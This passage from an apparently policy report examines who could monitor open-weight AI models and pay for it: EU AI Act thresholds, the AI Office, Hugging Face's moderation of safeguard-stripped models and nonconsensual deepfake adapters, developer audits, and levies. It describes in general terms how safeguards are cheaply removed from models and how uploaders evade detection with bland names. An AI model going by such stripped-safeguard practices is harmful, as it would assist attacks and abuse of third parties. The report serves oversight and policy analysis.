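The $4,400 is the House committees' estimate of the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model. The table assumes that all of it went on chips costing $3 an hour, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Even at ten times that amount, the modifier would be far below the threshold. Compressing a model or merging it with another usually takes very little computation, so these changes normally fall below the threshold too.

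A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure can use a substitute, which according to the law firm Freshfields is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. If Sorrel were a model without systemic risk and its training compute were unknown, the start-up's training would exceed the second figure, about 3 × 10²², but the hospital firm's would not.

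The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without much paperwork. That is a good reason to leave the hospital firm alone. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because removing safeguards takes little of it and teaching a model to write better medical letters may take more. When a modification to an ordinary model crosses the threshold, the new provider need only document the change and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, a large enough modification also requires the provider to notify the Commission.

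The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. The Commission could keep the threshold for ordinary modifications and add a separate test for people who deliberately remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. Without a change like this, the Commission will have nobody to question about most derivative models.

### Withdrawing a model that people have already copied

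If the Commission ordered Sorrel's withdrawal, its developer would have to take down the weights and stop offering the model to European customers. That would stop many businesses from adopting it, but it wouldn't delete the copies on anyone's computer. The stripped and compressed versions would also stay online, because other people uploaded them and the order is addressed to the developer. The hub, which has separate duties under EU law as a hosting service, would be responsible for removing those.

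Anonymous uploaders are well placed to avoid the Act. Most fall below the modification threshold, and the rules apply only to someone who supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a hobbyist who gives one away. An alert from the panel must also include a point of contact for the provider, and the Commission can't send a demand or a fine to an uploader it can't identify.

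The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers, and a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must have a representative in the EU. If the Chinese developer Moonshot ignored a fine, the Commission might struggle to collect it in Beijing, but Moonshot would risk losing European business customers. A smaller Chinese developer whose model qualifies for the Act's open-model exemption needs no representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact.

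A developer could also try to avoid responsibility by excluding the EU from its licence. According to PPC Land, the original developer of a model that others build into products stays responsible unless it explicitly rules out distribution in the EU. This exclusion won't stop people in Europe from downloading the model, but the duties may then pass to the company that builds it into a product.

A new ban avoids the threshold problem for one kind of harm because it applies regardless of how much computation went into a system. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. An app that undresses people in photographs without their consent is illegal even if its maker spent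 $20 modifying an open image model.

The ban covers systems, meaning usable products such as apps and chatbots, so it is less clear whether it applies to a file of model weights on a hub. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI products. A monitor could help these authorities by finding image models whose makers advertise the banned use and tracing which apps run them.

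### Staff and hired experts

The Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. They work in six units, only one of which is called AI Safety. Other units promote innovation, or AI in health care and robotics. The monitoring system described earlier needs 38 people, equal to about 30 per cent of the Office's staff.

In May, Christoph described the unit supervising the riskiest models as small and said few outside evaluators were qualified to help. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, had recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The letter says the strictest rules rely on what developers declare about themselves and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The Office can get some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing two advanced closed models in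 September.

The Office also hires outside groups. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9,080,000 in six lots. Five cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. For each, the contractors run workshops, build tests and monitor the risk over time. The sixth lot pays for software to test AI agents.

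FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the group that won the first lot. SecureBio, one of its partners, will adapt existing biological tests for the Commission, write new ones and compare the models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). The other partners are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work will take three years.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Until the end of 2028, they will send the Office regular reports on the risks and carry out extra evaluations when it needs them.

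The tender is a working example of a public body paying others to monitor AI, and it is cheap, at about €3 million a year over three years, roughly a third of the estimated cost of monitoring open models. Each lot gets about €500,000 a year on average, enough for two or three specialists. Neither of these groups has described any work on tracing derivatives. The Office could add a seventh lot for it, since collecting metadata and tracing derivatives would cost about $800,000 a year, perhaps a quarter of the tender's current cost.

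By hiring outsiders, the Office gets expertise without waiting for the Commission to recruit it, and keeps its legal powers. But few groups are suitable. SecureBio has also written tests for the American centre, so if the centre and the Office reach the same conclusion about a model, their results may be less independent than they look.

The evaluation rules require the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers during at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but a strict reading could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because developers are their other main customers.

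### Pressure from inside and outside

The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. The Office itself is supposed to help European companies develop and use AI. If it found a serious fault in an open model from Mistral, a leading French developer, it would have to recommend action against the kind of company the Commission is trying to help.

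The threat of American retaliation may be harder to resist. The Trump administration has issued an executive order threatening tariffs on countries that fine American technology companies, according to an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying. The two groups also found that nearly half of the organisations at special workshops on the EU's code of practice for model developers were American companies. The Commission said that everyone had an equal chance to take part.

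Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so American pressure may matter less for them. But that pressure also gives the Commission a reason to treat a Chinese model more harshly than an equally dangerous American one, and a monitor that did so would lose credibility with the Chinese companies it most needs to persuade.

The scientific panel is the main counterweight. According to the European Commission, its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most are academics. No country can have more than three members, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. They can gather their own evidence and alert the Office without a request from a politician.

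However, the Commission chooses the panel's members and can decline to renew them. Some also have other ties to the Office. The members include Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Alessandro Abate, whom the Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These ties make the panel less separate from the Office than it appears, though they don't make the two experts' advice worse.

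The panel may also be too slow for open models. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. If it took as long to meet about a new open model, the usual six weeks of interest in that model would already be over.

An outside monitor could shorten it. The panel may include any information it considers relevant in an alert, so it could use a finding from AISI or a university that has already traced and tested a dangerous model. If 31 members agreed, the panel would send the evidence to the AI Office, which can start its own evaluation and have the model withdrawn.

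## Hugging Face, the largest model hub

Hugging Face can take a model down in seconds, without a vote or a formal evaluation. It also has better data on open models than any government. But its staff mostly wait for others to report harmful models, and the company has agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, a chipmaker that benefits when more people run open models.

### What the hub can see

Anybody can read a model's page and copy its files, but Hugging Face can see more because its servers handle every download. It can find out which accounts and internet addresses fetched a file, and look up everything else the uploader has published or deleted.

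Suppose someone uploads a stripped copy of Sorrel on a Monday under the name "Test model" and deletes it that Friday. An outside monitor that collects new models once a month would never learn it existed. Hugging Face could estimate how many people downloaded it and find out whether the uploader had done this before.

The hub could also trace models as they arrive. It gains about 2,500 a day, and modelDNA takes two minutes to trace each one. That adds up to 83 hours of computing a day, which four computers could handle. A bigger reference library would slow the tracing, but the hub already has the files and wouldn't need to download anything.

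Like any outside monitor, Hugging Face cannot track a model once someone has downloaded it. Many copies appear on other hubs. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image generators advertised for purposes that at least one of the hubs restricts, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. It found 23,947, of which about 41 per cent were copies that one hub had taken from another.

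### What it can do about a model

The mildest measure is a gate, which requires people to agree to a condition before they can download the files. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the uploader sets the gate, and visitors often need to share only a username and an email address. A gate deters casual visitors and leaves a record, but a criminal can quickly open a new email account. Hugging Face can also label a model "Not For All Audiences", which adds a warning that visitors click through.

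The stronger measures are removing a model and suspending or closing the uploader's account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, lists both. Hugging Face gets these powers from its contract with users, which includes the policy through a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service as Binding Agreement*. The company therefore needs no court order, and it can act against an anonymous uploader whom the European Commission could never fine. Removing a model also interrupts any product that fetches it from the hub at every startup.

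Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and marks clean files "Safe", according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). But the scan looks for code that would attack the computer loading the model, so a model that writes ransomware on request can pass.

### The line on stripped models

Hugging Face promises "immediate action" against clear violations of its content policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, these include malicious code and anything "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems". The policy also forbids nonconsensual sexual content and any sexual content involving minors.

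It is unclear whether a model with its safeguards removed breaks these rules, because removing them doesn't prove that anyone designed the model for attacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai described as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found another of Audnai's stripped versions of GLM-5.3 still on the site, behind an access gate. Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another uploader offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested whether it could write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and not the others.

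Perhaps somebody had reported the first model and nobody had reported the rest. If the name made the difference, uploaders will choose blander names. The code-sharing site GitHub has a similar difficulty. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that staff consider how a project is configured and marketed when deciding whether it breaks the rules on sexual and extremist material. That is sensible for a tool with one obvious purpose, but a language model has thousands of uses and its uploader needn't advertise any of them.

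Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine". Many people want such models for harmless reasons, including security researchers tired of refusals. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model themselves but thinks offering the result to everyone is a different matter. Woodward's point is stronger for the most capable models, which cost thousands of dollars to strip, than for small ones that couldn't help much with an attack. Hugging Face could therefore base its rule on what a model can do. A stripped model that fails a screening test for hacking skill could stay up, and an expert could decide whether to keep one that passes.

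### How reports reach the staff

According to Hugging Face's help page *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion, while reporting a rude comment sends a private message to the moderation team. Using the report button for a dangerous model would therefore alert every visitor to the danger. A careful monitor would report the model by email, which the company also accepts.

Hugging Face chose public discussions because it wanted users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). This probably works well when a model has a missing licence or an embarrassing bias, since the uploader usually wants to fix the problem, but it is useless against someone who built a harmful model on purpose.

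Governments can influence removals too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that in 2023 Hugging Face took down models that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing, but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. China had recently blocked the site. A study by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, published within days of that story, examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. At the time, platforms relied on licences that ruled out certain uses, limits on access, automatic filters and rules drafted in public. None of these measures tested what an uploaded model could do.

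### The Civitai migration

Civitai provides the best evidence of what happens when somebody puts pressure on a hub. Many of its models are adapters, small files that let a general image generator produce one extra thing, such as a particular person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804, about 15 per cent, were adapters flagged as imitating real people.

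News reports had already shown that people used Civitai to make pornography of real people without their consent. Civitai acted in spring 2025, after its payment processors pressed it to. It tightened its rules on 23 April, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, an outside index of models from many hubs. In May, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people and gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models.

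Users had begun organising on Discord, a chat service, to save the models by copying them from Civitai to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that copied them in batches. By July there were more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Most imitated female celebrities. The pages had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the hub for a celebrity's name found nothing. People who wanted a model went to a separate website, typed in its old name or address, and got a link to the copy.

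Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the models Civitai had deleted. It included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, even if their names differ. Hugging Face could have compared the list with the hashes of its own files and found every exact copy, probably within minutes. An uploader can defeat this check by changing a single byte of the file, but comparing the weights would still reveal the match.

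Journalists searched for the models instead. More than a week after the story, the models were still up, and the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links. The company removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archive project in their profile. A spokesperson said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report what they found. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* objected that a company worth $4.5 billion shouldn't depend on journalists to find such models.

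The payment companies still achieved a lot. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about a tenth as many copies on Hugging Face. Casual visitors to Civitai would no longer come across such models. But the ban also made the surviving models harder to monitor, because a page that had once named the person its model imitated was now called "Test model". Payment companies can also press a hub only about things that embarrass them, which has so far meant pornography rather than hacking or biology.

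The copies also remained on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found that by May 2026 it was the main place where CivArchive's contributors stored files. CivArchive's harmful models linked to 942 repositories on Hugging Face. About 80 per cent of these had no description or an empty one, and only 12 per cent carried the "Not For All Audiences" label. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, just under the hub's limit of 10,000 per folder. Wang and colleagues identified 621 harmful models by searching Hugging Face directly, whereas CivArchive listed 2,099 with files stored there, so anyone who relied on the hub's own search would miss most of them.

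Only 424 accounts had uploaded all this. At an hour per account, one member of staff could review them in about eleven weeks.

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have banned, so that each can recognise exact copies immediately. This would be cheap, but hubs don't ban the same things. Civitai, for example, deleted two models that imitated Vladimir Putin, which some people might well want for satire. A shared list should therefore give the reason for each ban and let each hub decide for itself.

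### What the company gains from looking away

Hugging Face hosts public models free and earns its money from paid accounts and services for companies. Its revenue is running at about $150 million a year, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). The full monitoring system described earlier would cost about 7 per cent of that, a serious but not impossible expense. The hub would pay less than an outsider because it already has the metadata and the files.

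The company has little commercial reason to pay for monitoring. Customers benefit directly from the malware scan, since an infected file could damage their own computers. A test for hacking skill mostly protects people who pay Hugging Face nothing. Published results would also annoy the developers whose models attract people to the site. Stanciuc cites the hub's neutrality as a big reason 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it, and grading contributors' models would make the hub look less neutral. Some business customers might pay extra for tested models, but they would want tests of popular base models, not of the stripped copies they would never use.

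Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Money would then no longer be an obstacle to monitoring, since a year of it would cost less than a thousandth of the purchase price. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive writes that Nvidia can help improve the hub's safety and its evaluation of models, but he gives no details.

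Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would make the conflict of interest worse. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there, so a monitoring team at Hugging Face would be judging its owner's work. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips that run open models, and MacCarthy names it as a leader of the campaign that helped exempt these models from the US government's risk review.

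Huang makes a reasonable case for openness. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can choose the model that best suits the job. This spreads control over AI among more institutions. Hugging Face has long accepted that openness has drawbacks. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it acknowledged that a host can amplify harm and said that it weighed the competing considerations in each context. It has also called consent a core value. By that standard, its case for openness is very strong for the hospital firm's version of Sorrel but very weak for an adapter that imitates an actress without her consent.

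### Duties under European law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, treats Hugging Face as a hosting service. A host isn't liable for illegal material that users upload unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. It must give people a way to report illegal material and tell uploaders why it has removed something. The Act rules out any general duty to look for illegal material.

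A host that searches voluntarily doesn't lose this protection, but it must act on any illegal material it finds. So a hub that doesn't search saves the cost of both searching and acting on the results. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $9 million at Hugging Face's current revenue.

These duties also apply only to illegal material. A model built to produce child abuse images could well qualify, but a language model without safeguards is usually legal. If a monitor sent a notice about the stripped version of Sorrel, Hugging Face could review the notice under its own policy or ignore it.

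The Act is much stricter with platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their service creates and give approved researchers access to data. Hugging Face is probably too small for these rules. It has about 18 million users worldwide, although that figure leaves out visitors without accounts, whom the Act also counts.

Politicians have started to press Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a non-profit group, reported that only 3 per cent of the image-editing apps it audited on the hub showed any sign of moderating their output. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, then referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The same week, the American senator Margaret Hassan wrote to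 the company's chief executive to ask how someone could notify Hugging Face that a tool on its site had produced intimate images of them (Hassan, 2026). She set a deadline of 20 August, although a letter like this can't force a company to answer, only embarrass it.

### Outside money or outside access

A foundation or a government could pay for a separate monitoring team inside Hugging Face. The team would have the best data available and could ask colleagues to remove a file. But Hugging Face can already afford at least the cheaper parts of the work, such as tracing and checking hashes, so a grant would pay for work the company has so far chosen not to do. As the team's employer, the company could also delay a report on an important customer's model, move the team to other work, or close it when the grant ended.

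A good contract could prevent some of this. It could give the team the right to publish without the company's approval, let the funder appoint the team's head, and require the company to answer each warning within a few days. Even then, the team would need the company's cooperation every day, and Nvidia could decline to renew the contract.

Giving outsiders access to the data would be better. Hugging Face could send approved monitors a daily list of new models with their hashes, the hashes of files it has removed with its reasons, and daily download figures. None of this would reveal who downloaded what. A university group could then do the tracing and publish the results whether or not the company liked them. The company would still decide what to remove, but it could no longer say it hadn't known about the findings. If its responses to warnings were also public, everyone could see which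 ones it had ignored.

Hugging Face could stop sharing the data at any time, so a legal obligation to share it would make the arrangement safer. The Nvidia purchase is a chance to create one. The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department reviews mergers for their effect on competition, so it could hardly insist on a safety team. But it could reasonably require Nvidia to give outsiders the same data on models and downloads that its own staff see, because Nvidia would otherwise know far more than its rivals about which models people were starting to use.

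## Developers that release models, through levies or commitments

It seems fair to ask the companies that release open models to pay for monitoring, because they create the need for it and know the models best. A developer could monitor its own models' derivatives or hire somebody to do it. A government could also charge developers a compulsory levy and give the money to a monitor that the developers don't choose.

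Hiring a monitor might cost a developer the same as paying a levy, but a hired monitor can lose the contract. An experiment on factory inspections in India suggests that this risk strongly affects what inspectors report.

### What developers do after release

Developers do their most serious safety work on open models before release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to fine-tune it for malicious tasks. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

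OpenAI's test was sensible, but its standard depends on which models are already available. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best existing one, the danger can increase greatly over many releases without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI also applied the standard to itself, with no outside oversight. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since.

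After releasing a model's weights, developers rely mostly on licences, which put duties on users. Meta's policy for its Llama models lists forbidden uses and gives an address for reporting violations. Google's terms for Gemma 3 reserve a right to restrict misuse, but Google can't enforce this on an offline computer. Nvidia's 2025 open-model licence ended a user's rights if they removed safeguards without adding similar ones. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required the largest commercial products built on the model to display its name, which would help a monitor trace the model's use if sellers complied. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have released many models under standard software licences that put few duties on users and none on the developer. None of these licences commits a developer to look for altered copies.

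Companies' safety policies don't fill the gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them, including Meta's and Nvidia's but none from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Common elements include keeping the weights secure, limiting who can use a dangerous capability, and stopping deployment if such a capability emerges. These are sensible plans for a closed model, but once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer secure them or limit who uses a dangerous capability, and it can't fully stop deployment.

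A developer could still do a good deal. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, argues on dri.es that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Drupal's developers can't control what people do with their code. But when somebody privately reports a security flaw, they keep it quiet while they prepare a fix, then publish the fix and tell site owners to install it. Sorrel's developer could handle reports about Sorrel the same way. A new version would help the hospital firm, although the person who stripped Sorrel on purpose wouldn't install it.

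Sorrel's developer could also trace the model's descendants cheaply. Even Alibaba could trace all the known derivatives of Qwen in about 210 days of computer time. Sorrel's developer has the original tests, knows what was in the training data, and could recognise a skill that somebody had added. Even if it shared only the list of derivatives and their parents, outside monitors could spend their money on testing instead of tracing.

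However, the developer has little reason to look for misuse. Evidence that altered copies of Sorrel are helping criminals would suggest that releasing Sorrel was a mistake, and it might help a victim's lawyers. A developer would also monitor only its own models. If somebody merged Sorrel with a Qwen model, each company could reasonably say that the other was responsible for the result.

### Hiring an outside auditor

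Six American companies have promised to let outsiders check their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

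- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to complete any work.

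Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The accord may still do some good, because companies that have publicly promised to hire an auditor by a certain day will probably hire one.

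It is less clear whether the accord covers open weights. Neither Mascellino nor Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which draws on a White House statement, reports an exemption for open models or any duty specific to them. On the most natural reading, a signatory's controls apply to an open frontier model while the company trains it and wherever the company runs it, but probably not to copies that other people run. Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 could be the first test of this.

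*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the government's separate, voluntary review before release would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. So the accord's auditors might be the only outsiders to examine a signatory's open model before release.

The accord asks auditors to examine the company's controls. If Meta has a team that follows Muse Spark's derivatives, an auditor can check whether the team does its job, but without such a team the auditor may have nothing to check. The strongest Chinese developers of open models haven't signed the accord.

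### What developers allow outsiders to publish

Anthropic keeps some control over the outside evaluators it lets in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and likened them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

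OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These are better terms than a company's right to approve every report. Whether they would be good enough for monitoring open models depends on the details. A month's delay matters little in a study of how a company trains its models, but it would make a warning about a new open model nearly useless, because most of the interest in the model would have passed. The agreed scope matters even more. If Sorrel's developer hired a monitor to test only the original model, the monitor could publish all its findings without mentioning the stripped copy.

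With a closed model, an evaluator accepts such conditions partly because it can't test the model without the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that outsiders almost never receive a closed model's weights, and that testing the model through the company's service reveals the test questions to the company. A trial with Google's Gemini hid the questions from Google, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

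An outside monitor of Sorrel already has the weights, so it has no reason to give up the right to publish in return for access. It needs money from the developer, which a developer can provide without gaining a say in the results.

Developers also disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares their proposals for federal law. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator couldn't block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. For an open model, only the power to block would help much, because the government can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

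### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

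Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

First, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Second, they paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually costs, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Third, engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. Fourth, in the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely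 their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

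Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly under the new one, where the client had no say in the fee, than under the old one, where the client paid them. This makes it hard to argue that the new rules merely attracted better auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Over the years around the experiment, the regulator used its harshest measures, such as threatening closure or cutting off the electricity, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit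 at $7,300.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think higher pay alone would have done little, since auditors could have pocketed it. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the experiment supports separating auditors from their clients' money but didn't test whether factories would accept a levy.

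### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on developers for work has the same reason to please them as an auditor in Surat has to please its clients. The evaluator may also find this easier, because it can do so without falsifying any numbers. Sulphur dioxide has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, but there is no legal limit on a model's hacking skill. An evaluator can therefore choose tests that are less likely to reveal a problem, stop each attempt a little sooner, or describe a bad result as "modest".

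Tests are much easier to repeat on open models than on factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and an engineer can get different readings even if both are honest. Sorrel's weights never change, so a second team can download the same file and repeat the tests as often as it likes.

Repeating a fifth of the full evaluations in the monitoring budget would also be fairly cheap. It would take 500 working days, or a year's work for a little over two people, and about $260,000 of computing. The total of roughly $830,000 would add about 7 per cent to the bill.

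Randomly assigning evaluators to AI models is harder than randomly assigning auditors was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the work was routine. Few groups can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, and several of them already work with the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors stay with a client for more than a year in complicated fields where learning the client's business takes time. A levy-funded body could assign each evaluator a few model families for three years and then rotate the assignments, with another group repeating a sample of the tests.

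The factories cleaned up because a regulator would otherwise punish them. A monitor of open models could have honest evaluators and still change little if nobody acted on their reports.

### The Digital Services Act fee

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges the largest online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on each service's average number of monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025).

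The law also caps a company's payment at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. This protects companies from a large bill in a bad year, but a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports that Meta and TikTok complained about this. Copying the cap would be a mistake for AI, where a fast-growing developer can have large sales and no profit for years.

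Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court, and the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting those fees on 10 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). The companies won on procedural grounds, because the Commission had set its method of counting users in the same decisions that set each company's fee. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*, the judges considered the method an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that supplements the law.

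The companies still had to pay. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) quotes the court as finding no error in the obligation to pay. The judges kept the annulled decisions in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct them. That period began on the day of the judgment according to Law Society Gazette, but on the day the judgment became final according to Brussels Signal. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could either adopt a new delegated act or add the counting method to its existing regulation on fees.

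So the principle of the fee survived, and the mistake was fairly easy to avoid. Anyone drafting a levy on AI developers should expect them to challenge the formula and put the full formula in the law from the start, including how to count whatever the levy is based on.

Meta expected to pay a fee of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal. That fee alone would cover roughly the whole cost of monitoring open models, estimated above at $11.2 million.

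### What to charge for

A government could base a levy on releases, downloads, revenue or computing power. The table shows the rate needed on each to raise $11.2 million a year.

| Basis | Charge that would raise $11.2 million |
|---|---|
| Releases | $59,000 on each of 190 notable models |
| Downloads | 1 cent on each of 1.12 billion downloads |
| Revenue | 0.02% of $56 billion |
| Computing power | 1% of the cost of training 45 models like Sorrel |

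Charging for each release is the simplest option, and it bills the developers whose releases create the monitoring work. But a flat fee of $59,000 is trivial for Alibaba and ruinous for a university department. It would be worse for a government to spread the charge over all of the roughly 900,000 models that people upload in a year, at about $12 each, because hobbyists would move their derivatives to places where nobody could find them, and a monitor depends on people publishing openly.

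A charge per download would rise with a model's popularity, which is a rough guide to how much a fault in it matters. At one cent per download, OpenAI would pay about $360,000 a year for gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month. But download counts are easy to inflate. Some products download a model again every time they start, and a competitor could run up a developer's bill with a short script. Meta and the Commission have already gone to court over how to count users, and counting downloads would lead to long legal disputes too.

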